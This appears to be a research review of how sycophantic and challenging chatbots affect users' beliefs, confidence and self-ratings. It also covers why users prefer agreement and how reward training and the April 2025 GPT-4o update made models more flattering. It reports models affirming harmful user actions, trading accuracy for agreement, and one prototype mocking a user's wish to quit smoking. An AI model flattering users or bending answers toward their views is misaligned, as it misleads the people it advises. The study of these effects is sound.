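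*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI models' own overconfidence, describes reflecting on why one might be wrong as one of the most useful general remedies for bias in people, and adds that inviting people to consider what they do not know also moderates overconfidence. In both cases, people come up with the doubts themselves, whereas a chatbot that argues the opposite case supplies the doubts for them and can make a poor case sound convincing.

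In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true or false. In 448 sessions, people gave an answer, questioned a GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which side to argue regardless of the person's answer or the truth, so in about half the sessions it argued against what the person had said.

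| First answer | Adviser's position | Right afterwards | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Argued against the answer | 74.7% | 83 |
| Wrong | Argued for the answer | 18.9% | 90 |
| Right | Argued against the answer | 49.3% | 140 |
| Right | Argued for the answer | 89.6% | 135 |

When the adviser opposed people's answers, 75% of those who were wrong changed their minds, but so did 51% of those who were right. Because more people had started out right, the adviser misled 71 and corrected only 62. Overall accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

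Whether indiscriminate opposition helps therefore depends on how often people are right to begin with. If *a* is the share of people who start with the right answer, and the same proportions change their minds, then:

change in accuracy = 0.747 × (1 − *a*) − 0.507 × *a*

This is positive only when *a* is below about 60%. This kind of devil's advocate would help people on questions they usually get wrong and harm them on questions they usually get right. The threshold is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from one model and one subject area, and each person took part in several sessions.

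Rahman and colleagues also tested a debate, in which two GPT-4o advisers argued opposite sides and the person could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. People who started with the correct answer were much less likely to abandon it after a debate. Even among those who had been at least 70% confident, 27% of correct answers became wrong with the single adviser, compared with 13% with the debate.

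Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy after the debates. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after talking to one adviser and slightly worse than they did after a debate. People who heard a debate were still overconfident, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

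These results resemble those of the number game, where examples chosen without regard to the person's guess worked better than examples chosen to contradict it. A chatbot that always opposes the user selects its evidence based on what the user thinks, just as a sycophantic one does. If the user is right, constant opposition gives them a misleading sample of the evidence.

A later experiment also found that debates helped, though less conclusively. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life). They arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. After people read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5,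 accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

This does not establish that a debate was better than a single adviser, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference in their final accuracy would run from about −6 to +24 percentage points. The result agrees with Rahman and colleagues' finding but adds only modest support for it.

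Carro and colleagues also checked whether people who felt sure after a debate were more likely to be right. Of all participants who read a debate on the question they had answered, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. This rose to 74.0% among those who were at least 75% confident and 75.0% among those who were at least 85% confident. More confident participants were therefore right more often, but that last group was still overconfident by 10 points or more.

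One possible reason is that people pick up confidence from the model. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an experiment with 1,364 participants, seeing a model's answers and stated confidence appeared to make people considerably more confident. Models are often overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. A chatbot that argues against a user's mistake this confidently could correct it but leave the user just as overconfident about the new answer.

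People can also challenge the chatbot. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge a model's answers, the researchers read 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer even though the model's guess was wrong. In 40 of them, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

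## Can challenge lower self-ratings while beliefs stay the same?

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* included chatbots that challenged participants. According to press coverage, these chatbots did not change participants' political beliefs but led them to rate themselves as less intelligent, moral, empathic, informed, kind and insightful.

The evidence for both parts of this claim is weak. Beliefs may well have changed, since Iyer reports that the challenging chatbot made attitudes less extreme compared with the control condition. In their abstract, Rathje and colleagues report that sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but they do not mention any fall in self-ratings after challenging chatbots. The press coverage could be accurate even if self-ratings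 did not fall, because it may compare the challenging group with the sycophantic one.

Neither the abstract nor Hedrih's summary gives the size of any change in self-ratings, but the smallest statistically significant difference between two groups can be roughly estimated from the number of participants. With about 271 people in each group and one self-rating per person, it is about 0.17 standard deviations, or 3.4 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation were 20. It would be smaller if the researchers combined several experiments or also asked for self-ratings before the chat.

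Participants rated their own traits, but nobody tested their abilities. A lower rating for intelligence therefore doesn't mean that someone reasoned worse after the chat or had overestimated themselves before it. Ratings fell on six traits, but this is weaker evidence than six independent findings would be, because people who feel good about themselves tend to rate themselves highly on everything.

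### How to tell whether two effects differ

Self-ratings can fall significantly while beliefs show no significant change, even when the two effects are similar in size. In this invented example, 271 people talk to a challenging chatbot and 271 are in a control group. All effects are in standard deviations, and the intervals are calculated assuming that people's self-ratings are unrelated to how extreme their opinions are.

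| Outcome | Challenging group minus control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| Attitude extremity | −0.12 | −0.29 to +0.05 |
| Difference between the two effects | −0.08 | −0.32 to +0.16 |

The last row shows that the chatbot's effects on self-ratings and extremity could easily be equal. A journalist could still report that it lowered self-ratings but not extremity, because only the interval for self-ratings excludes zero.

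To test the difference directly, researchers would put both outcomes on the same scale and calculate a gap for each participant:

gap = (self-rating ÷ standard deviation of self-ratings) − (extremity ÷ standard deviation of extremity)

The researchers would then compare the average gap in the challenging group with that in the control group. With 271 people in each group, the two averages would have to differ by about 0.24 standard deviations before the researchers could conclude that challenge affects self-ratings more than extremity. For example, if extremity fell by 0.12 standard deviations, self-ratings would have to fall by about 0.36.

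This comparison can still mislead if one outcome is noisier than the other, because random variation in people's answers makes an effect look smaller in standard deviations. An average over six traits usually contains less noise than a single question about gun control. Suppose the true effect on both outcomes is a drop of 0.20 standard deviations, and noise makes up 10% of the variation in self-ratings but 40% of the variation in extremity. The researchers would then observe drops of about 0.19 and 0.15.

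To show that beliefs stayed the same, researchers have to separately rule out any change large enough to matter. In the example, extremity could have fallen by as much as 0.29 standard deviations.

### Three weeks of conversations

Rathje and colleagues used single, brief conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. Their sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group that only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

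Participants with a chatbot were meant to have 12 conversations with it, each at least seven turns long, and 84% completed them all. They chose from 16 personal topics, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. In each topic, the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise. The researchers designed the topics this way because uncritical support could do harm in these situations, so they expected a sycophantic chatbot to differ most from the others.

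At the end, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than people who had used the neutral one. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to +0.17 (calculated from the published p-value), so a small rise is possible but a large one is unlikely.

When people compared themselves with specific people in their lives, the difference was 0.11, with an interval from about −0.01 to +0.23. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This is some evidence against the idea that the sycophantic chatbot made users think less of their friends and relatives by siding against them.

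Intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's own beliefs may be wrong, was also almost the same in the sycophantic and neutral groups (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). Two opposite effects could have cancelled out. Constant affirmation might make people less humble, but users of the sycophantic chatbot also felt more understood, and earlier research on human relationships found that people become more humble when they feel understood.

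These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Rathje and colleagues. A short chat could raise self-ratings for an hour without any lasting effect. The comparison groups may matter too, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, while Rathje and colleagues may have compared theirs with a challenging one. The topic might also matter, since praising someone's political argument compliments their intelligence more obviously than supporting their decision to end a friendship.

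In their main article, Ibrahim and colleagues compare self-ratings only between the sycophantic and neutral groups, so we can't tell from it whether three weeks of being challenged lowers self-ratings. After each conversation, users of the challenging chatbot reported feeling worse, less understood and less certain of their own perspective than users of the sycophantic one. Over the three weeks, however, the sycophantic chatbot affected emotional well-being no differently from the neutral or challenging one.

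The sycophantic chatbot seems to have influenced how people saw their dealings with others more than how they saw themselves. Its users rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about as much time with other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, a gap that shrank to 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues think the narrower gap partly explains the lower satisfaction, but they did not vary the gap directly.

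### Why self-ratings might fall when beliefs do not

If challenge does lower self-ratings more than beliefs, there are several possible reasons, and they lead to different predictions.

| Possible explanation | Self-ratings that should fall | When the fall should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and long rehearsal hold political opinions in place, while self-ratings follow recent feedback | Those closest to what the chatbot criticised | When the feedback is recent and specific |
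| People infer their standing from how others treat them | All of them | When the chatbot is cold or disrespectful |
| Failing to answer an argument feels like incompetence | Intelligent, informed and insightful | When the chatbot has strong facts and the user has no reply |
| Contradiction puts people in a bad mood | All of them, including traits the chat never touched | Straight after the chat |
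| Participants guess what the researchers expect | Those with an obvious link to the chat | When the survey follows directly from the chat |

Rathje and colleagues tested whether facts or validation caused some of the effects they found, but in their abstract they do not attribute the change in self-ratings to either. None of the other chatbot experiments discussed here varied one of these causes and then measured how people rated their own traits, so the available evidence is indirect.

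The first explanation requires self-ratings to be easier to change than political opinions, but broad self-ratings may not be. In an experiment with repeated chatbot conversations, *Tailored to you* (2026) measured general self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope and achieve things. People's ratings in the first session strongly predicted their ratings in the fifth, and personalised replies did not change the ratings. The experiment did not vary how much the chatbots challenged people, but the result suggests that general views of oneself are fairly stable.

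Narrow self-ratings may be easier to shift than broad ones. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), people's belief in their ability to write tended to fall after they received criticism of their writing. Every group received criticism, so the fall could instead have come from answering the same questions twice. If narrow self-ratings do shift more easily, someone who loses an argument about gun control should feel less informed about gun control before they feel less intelligent in general. And if opinions on gun control resist challenge because people have built an identity around the issue, challenge should move opinions more on an unfamiliar issue.

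Some evidence suggests that people feel less respected when a chatbot disagrees with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, point out flaws in the user's reasoning and stay respectful. Participants still rated it less respectful than the default version and the two sycophantic ones.

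The type of chatbot did not significantly affect how often participants changed their opinions, but participants were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions after talking to the objective version than the default one. This is the closest parallel to the reported split between beliefs and self-ratings. However, confidence in an opinion is different from a view of oneself. With about 50 people per chatbot, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference in how often opinions changed.

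Feeling less respected may not be enough to lower a person's view of their own traits. In *Higher in status, (Even) better-than-average*, Varnum (2015) found that people who saw themselves as higher in social status also had a stronger tendency to rate themselves as better than average. But when he tried to temporarily change people's sense of status, power or dominance, this tendency changed by only 0.04 to 0.14 standard deviations.

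Ibrahim and colleagues' results also count against the idea that people rate themselves according to how a chatbot treats them. In another experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those given the sycophantic one rated it much higher for validating them and recognising their strengths, by 0.73 standard deviations. But three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot hardly changed how people compared themselves with the average person. People evidently notice when a chatbot treats them well without concluding that they are better than they thought. Poor treatment could have a stronger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

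Losing an argument would more naturally make someone feel uninformed than unkind, so a feeling of incompetence is a hard way to explain why the press coverage lists kindness, morality and empathy alongside intelligence. A chatbot could make someone feel unkind by making a moral case, for instance by describing the victims of shootings to someone who opposes gun control. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues was suited to testing whether a feeling of incompetence lowers self-ratings, because only some of the challenging chatbots supplied facts. If so, people who met opposing facts should have felt less informed than people who met only disagreement, but should have rated their own kindness about the same.

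The research on peer review supports this explanation slightly more than the one about respect. Some writers received their criticism along with an AI summary that reworded it positively. Their belief in their writing ability still tended to fall, which suggests that the substance of the criticism mattered more than its tone. However, a challenge might raise the self-ratings of people who think they answered it well, much as it raised certainty in Tormala and Petty's research.

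Mood could explain a fall across every trait, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better after sycophantic conversations than after challenging ones. If so, the effect might last only as long as the mood, which would fit their finding that self-ratings hardly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups at the end of the study. Researchers could test this by asking participants to rate traits unrelated to the conversation, such as musical ability. A bad mood should lower those ratings too, but losing an argument about gun control should not.

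The split is less likely to come from participants guessing the purpose of the study. Someone who has just spent ten minutes arguing about gun control can easily see why the researchers ask about it again, but has less reason to expect a question about kindness. If participants were trying to give the expected answers, their stated opinions should have moved at least as much as their self-ratings. Researchers could check this by asking for self-ratings in a survey that seems unrelated.

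### More accurate or merely lower?

Most people rate themselves above average, but many of them may be right, so a fall in self-ratings is not necessarily a correction. *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because “Average” Is Often Construed as Below-Median* argues that when people picture an average person, they often think of someone whose ability is below the median. If that imagined person is better than only 40% of the population, then 60% of people can truthfully say that they are better than average. A conversation could also lower someone's self-rating without changing their view of their own ability, by raising their opinion of the average person. For instance, it might show them that people on the other side have good reasons.

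Lowering everyone's self-rating makes some people less accurate, even when the group overrates itself overall, just as lowering everyone's confidence does. Suppose five people rate their own intelligence as a percentile, the share of the population they think they outscore, and a chatbot that challenges them lowers each rating by 10 points.

| True percentile | Self-rating before | Self-rating after |
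|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 46 |
| 30 | 58 | 48 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 70 | 62 | 52 |
| 90 | 64 | 54 |

The average self-rating falls from 60 to 50, which is correct for the group as a whole. But the average error falls only from 23.6 points to 21.6, because the two most able people already underrated themselves and now underrate themselves even more.

To find out whose self-ratings became more accurate, researchers would need an independent measure of each trait. They could compare self-rated knowledge of gun policy with quiz scores, and self-rated kindness with ratings from friends.

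Whether a lower rating is justified also depends on what the person learned from the conversation. Someone who learns that they had never heard of most of the research on gun control has good reason to rate themselves as less informed, but almost no new evidence about how kind they are. A chatbot that argues about policy might therefore correct people's view of their knowledge, but it can do little to correct their ratings of their own kindness and morality, which are probably the most inflated. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* cites several studies in which people placed themselves further above the average person on moral traits such as honesty than on competence.

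A lower self-rating probably harms some people more than others. In Varnum's studies, people who saw themselves as low in status showed a smaller better-than-average effect, so a chatbot that lowered everyone's self-rating by the same amount would be more likely to make these people underrate themselves. People who already underrate themselves, perhaps because they are depressed, would benefit least from such a chatbot.

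*On being better than average in values* cites research linking favourable self-ratings with higher self-esteem and better mental and physical health. These links do not show that a lower self-rating makes anyone less healthy, since good health and self-esteem may lead people to rate themselves highly. A drop that ends with the experiment is also unlikely to do much harm. The risk would be greater if frequent challenges kept a person's self-rating low, but people who talked with a challenging chatbot for three weeks did not end up with lower emotional well-being than those who talked with a sycophantic one.

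A lower self-rating could be worth some discomfort if it led people to do better work. In the peer-review experiment, both groups of writers tended to lose confidence in their writing ability, but those who received the positive summary felt more capable of revising their text than those who received only the criticism. People can therefore think less of their skill and still feel able to improve a particular piece of work.

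However, challenging people does not automatically improve their work. In a second experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 198 people drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from a chatbot. The objective version led people to lengthen their drafts more than the milder of the two sycophantic versions did. But when another AI model graded the final emails without knowing which chatbot had given the feedback, their quality did not differ significantly between the groups.

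## Do users prefer agreeable chatbots, and does that shape how they are built?

A chatbot can challenge people only while they keep using it, and companies have little reason to build one that users avoid. In the political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to challenging ones, both in their ratings and when given a choice. That comparison doesn't show whether people enjoy agreement or merely dislike opposition.

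### Liking, choosing and coming back

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then exchange three rounds of messages with each of a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. The chatbots were called Models A, B and C and appeared in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 273 people (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. The other two got 125 and 102 votes, but these counts are calculated from the published test statistic, which can't show which chatbot got more. At most 25% therefore chose the neutral chatbot, which should have done about as well as the sycophantic one if people merely disliked opposition.

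People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best. Compared with those who picked the challenging chatbot, they also found their choice easier to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. These preferences differ somewhat from what people say they want from AI. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support mattered to them. Those thinking of a close friend or relative valued emotional support 0.77 standard deviations more than those thinking of an AI did, while the two groups valued information about equally.

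The advantage also lasted through the three-week experiment, when users had more to go on than a first impression from three rounds of messages. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral or challenging one did. They also felt increasingly understood over the weeks, although the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. People generally remained more inclined to take a personal problem to friends and family than to their chatbot, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

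Yet the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three types of chatbot. Participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence of whether they would have kept using the challenging chatbot without one. It does suggest that most people will tolerate regular challenges if they have some other reason to continue.

An experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, compared a default chatbot with one that agreed with users and one that challenged them. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 people each discussed their own relationship problem with one of the three. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

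People can feel they have learned something without learning it, and Hall and Hart did not test whether anyone made a better decision. Longer replies are also ambiguous, because people may write more to resist a chatbot, as the warned participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study did.

Lee reports that the default chatbot in this experiment resembled the agreeing one in how much people liked it, enjoyed the conversation and thought about their replies. That would make sense if the default chatbot already agreed with people most of the time. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and Stanford University (2026) reports that the models often did so even when users described harmful or illegal behaviour. But the default and agreeing chatbots may still have differed somewhat. If the three groups had 146 people each, the experiment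 would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

Disagreement may also make people less willing to use a chatbot again. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 US adults considered an imagined dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. After making a choice, they read an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, but being challenged did not significantly reduce their confidence. Those who were challenged saw the AI as more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations. This is weaker evidence than a choice between chatbots they had used, because they only reported their interest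 after one reply about somebody else's problem.

### When agreement lowers trust

People don't always trust an agreeable chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues found that they did in conversations about personal conflicts, but they compared it with a chatbot that disapproved of the user. Song and colleagues also included a balanced chatbot in their experiment, in which students discussed economic growth and the environment. Students' average trust rating was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the one that reinforced their arguments and 4.56 for the one that opposed them. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than each of the others. The difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that agreement earned more trust than balance.

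One student distrusted the opposing chatbot because it switched to the student's opinion after a single question. Giving way to a user can evidently make a chatbot seem unreliable as well as friendly.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested what happens when a chatbot changes its position to match the user's. They asked 224 people to discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Two started with a balanced view and gradually adopted the user's opinion, while the other two stayed balanced. In each pair, one chatbot was warm and enthusiastic and the other was detached.

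When a warm chatbot changed its position to match the user's, people trusted it less than a warm one that stayed balanced, but when a detached chatbot did so, they trusted it more than a detached one that stayed balanced. Trust seemed to depend on how authentic the chatbot appeared. Someone who says that self-driving cars frighten them may become suspicious if a chatbot praises their insight and drops the arguments it has just made for the cars. If it drops the same arguments in a flat tone, it may seem to have reconsidered.

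University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) attributes the suspicion to compliments, but in the 2025 version of the study, the detached chatbot's prompt also included an instruction to compliment what users wrote. The difference may therefore come more from the warmth of the language than from the presence of praise. Either way, the style users trust most may not be effusive. A company that looked for it might end up with a detached chatbot that adopted users' opinions, which is harder for them to notice.

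### Why more sycophancy did not please people

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the main evidence that users' preference for agreement has limits. After each conversation in their experiment on decisions, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so people had some reason to answer honestly.

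The table shows the average for each outcome and how it changed with the chatbot's instructions and the underlying model.

| Outcome | Average | More sycophantic instead of default | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The extra sycophancy made people like the chatbot slightly less, though too little for most users to notice. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on wanting the same chatbot again runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 percentage points. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore have good evidence that greater sycophancy did not attract users in these tasks, but only weak evidence that it drove them away. Using the newer model made more difference than changing the instructions, so a company that wanted people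 to come back would have gained more by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

People in this experiment may have wanted less agreement because they could see its drawbacks. The more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, gave that answer less often, which is an obvious problem for someone working out a tax bill. The drawbacks are harder to see in personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic and neutral chatbots almost the same for information after discussing a personal situation. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also wanted to consult AI more often on tasks with a right answer than on moral ones, which suggests that they valued its help mainly as information.

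This explanation would be easy to test with the same 30 tasks. If it is right, the more sycophantic chatbot should have lost more approval on tax questions than on decisions about how much money to share with a stranger.

A second possibility is that default chatbots already agree with people about as much as they want. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, while Rathje and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a challenging one. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral chatbot, so it too was less agreeable than a default model. People could therefore prefer agreement to neutrality or challenge and still not want more of it than a default chatbot provides.

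Hall and Hart's results favour this second explanation. Their participants discussed relationships, a topic on which people might want a lot of validation, but they seem to have liked the agreeing chatbot no more than the default one. If the difference between practical and personal tasks explained everything, they should have clearly preferred the agreeing chatbot. But the two explanations are compatible. People may want more agreement about a breakup than about a tax bill, and default chatbots may already provide roughly as much as they want in each case.

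### How a preference gets into a model

Users do not have to switch products for their preferences to affect a chatbot. Companies also use people's judgements directly in training, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score.
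3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores.

A common formula connects the scores to the choices:

chance that people pick A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two answers are equally accurate and well written, but one agrees with the user and people pick it 60% of the time. The formula then implies that the agreeing answer scores about 0.41 points higher. The reward model can learn to favour agreement from these choices alone, without anyone labelling agreement as good.

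Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. In the standard mathematical version of the third step, the chatbot gains reward for high scores but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If training finds the best balance between the two, then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. A chatbot that originally agreed half the time would agree 60% of the time if β were 1, 88% if β were 0.2 and 98% if β were 0.1. The people choosing between answers would have the same mild preference in all three cases. Real training is more complicated, and the scores also reflect accuracy, clarity and whatever else people notice. But the calculation shows how a chatbot could become much more agreeable than its raters would have asked for.

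Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic gave early evidence for the first two steps in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to Lee, they found that both people and the models trained to predict people's choices more often picked answers that matched the user's opinion, and sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. Selecting answers that scored well, or training for them, sometimes reduced accuracy.

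People did not always prefer the agreeable answer, and they can reward correct answers when they recognise them, but they cannot always do so. Someone who believes a false claim about nutrition and compares two confident answers may well choose the one that supports the claim, because they have no other way of telling which is right. Hiring more people with the same belief would only reinforce the error in the reward model.

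### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI accidentally showed how quickly user feedback can change a product. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to reverse the update three days later.

Lee summarises OpenAI's own account of what went wrong. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This weakened the influence of the existing rewards, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can also favour more agreeable replies, which made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

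Adding a new reward can make a chatbot favour flattery even if the old reward stays in place. Suppose, as an invented example, that the existing reward scores an honest criticism 1 point above a flattering reply, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the company multiplies the users' ratings by 0.25 and adds them to the existing reward, the criticism still scores half a point higher. If it multiplies them by 0.75, the flattering reply scores half a point higher. The company has changed only the weight it gives to users' ratings, without deciding to build a flattering chatbot and without any change in what users prefer.

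The episode is strong evidence that users' approval can make a commercial chatbot more agreeable, because the account comes from the company that trained the model and knew what had changed. It doesn't show how much of the agreeableness in ordinary models comes from users' approval. OpenAI had combined the new reward with other changes, and the model had been in use for almost a year before the update.

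It also shows that ratings of single replies are a poor measure of what users or companies want from a product. A person can press thumbs-up on ten flattering replies in a row and then decide that the chatbot is useless as an adviser, which those ratings would not capture.

Companies have continued to find sycophancy in newer models. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a 2026 analysis by Anthropic, found that sycophancy occurs most often when people ask for relationship advice. They also cite it as evidence that users can push a chatbot towards validation during a conversation. A user who keeps rejecting unwelcome answers can therefore get agreement from a model that did not offer it at first.

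### Does competition make chatbots more agreeable?

Lee argues that if companies alone decide how much their chatbots challenge people, competition will favour the more pleasant version. This is plausible because people enjoy agreement and return to products they enjoy, so a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable risks losing them to a rival. If this pressure were strong and unlimited, models should have become more sycophantic as more companies entered the market.

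Conlon and Schwardmann looked for such a trend in 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.6 Flash and several versions of GPT-5.6. They sent every model the same 60 opening messages, two for each of their 30 tasks, with the user leaning opposite ways in the two messages. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But none was as one-sided as the chatbot they had instructed to be more sycophantic, and nearly three-quarters were less one-sided than their default chatbot.

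The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the researchers found no significant trend after 2024. The share of supporting arguments fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.3 (calculated from the published p-value), which is consistent with a slow rise but not a rapid one. Measures of flattery and explicit agreement showed no significant trend either.

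Heterodox Academy's *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?* reports the opposite pattern in a smaller set of models. When users pushed back against an answer, newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet flattered them more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Conlon and Schwardmann examined only first replies, so they could not have detected such a change. Their larger sample is better evidence about the market as a whole, but it covers only the start of conversations, and mostly questions about money, policy and games rather than relationships.

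Heterodox Academy also reports that flattery appeared in about 10% of replies from some models and more than 50% from others. Such large differences would be hard to explain if competition forced every company to make its models agree with users at the same high rate.

All 102 models favoured the user's side, but this does not show that competition caused it. A company with no rivals would get a similar result if it trained its model on people's choices between answers. Hall and Hart lean towards the view that chatbots are agreeable because people prefer validation. But their experiment used finished models, so it could show that people like agreement but not how the models became agreeable.

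The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people will keep using a chatbot because they like it. Most of the evidence comes from ratings, stated intentions and choices between unnamed chatbots that were free to try. None of these experiments followed people as they moved between real products, where price, accuracy and habit would also matter. Two experiments come closest. In the three-week experiment, people kept using the challenging chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a better model mattered more to people's choices than a more flattering one.

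A fairly agreeable chatbot therefore probably competes better than one that constantly objects, but the evidence does not suggest that more agreement is always an advantage. There is also room for less agreeable products, since 45% of participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot after trying all three.

However, a company does not have to make its chatbot equally agreeable to everyone. A chatbot that remembers its users could learn which of them enjoy an argument and which leave when it contradicts them. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT's memory could increase the effects of sycophancy, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation can make it worse. A survey that sends every model the same 60 messages, with no user history, would not detect a chatbot that had become more agreeable only to users who wanted that.

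## Which ways of building in challenge have been tested?

A company could make its chatbot challenge users harshly or politely, ask them questions, or present several points of view. It could also leave the chatbot unchanged and warn people about it. Researchers have tested some of these options on thousands of people and others only on AI models. They have proposed the rest without testing them.

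### Harsh chatbots for people who ask for them

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) argued in *Antagonistic AI* that rude, dismissive or confrontational chatbots can sometimes help people, for instance by exposing weak ideas or preparing them for a hostile conversation. One of their prototypes, Debbie Downer, harshly criticised any idea the user typed in, and one of the researchers kept using it at work. Other trials went less well. In one, the language model Llama 2 told a researcher that quitting smoking was a stupid idea and that they probably weren't serious about it.

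They therefore set three conditions: consent, context and framing. Consent means that users choose the antagonism after a thorough briefing and can stop it at any moment. Someone who asks for harsh criticism of their ideas has not agreed to attacks on their identity. Context means that the designer takes account of the user's mood and circumstances, since the same remark may help a person one day and hurt them the next. Framing means explaining the purpose of the harshness or placing it in a story. For example, one imagined product would play a hostile relative so that a gay teenager could practise coming out.

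The proposal was based on the researchers' own trials and a two-hour design workshop with 17 people recruited through university mailing lists and personal contacts. The participants invented products such as Holmes.ai, which would make sarcastic remarks to people about to overspend on takeaway food. Nobody measured whether such products would help, and Cai and colleagues called for controlled evaluations.

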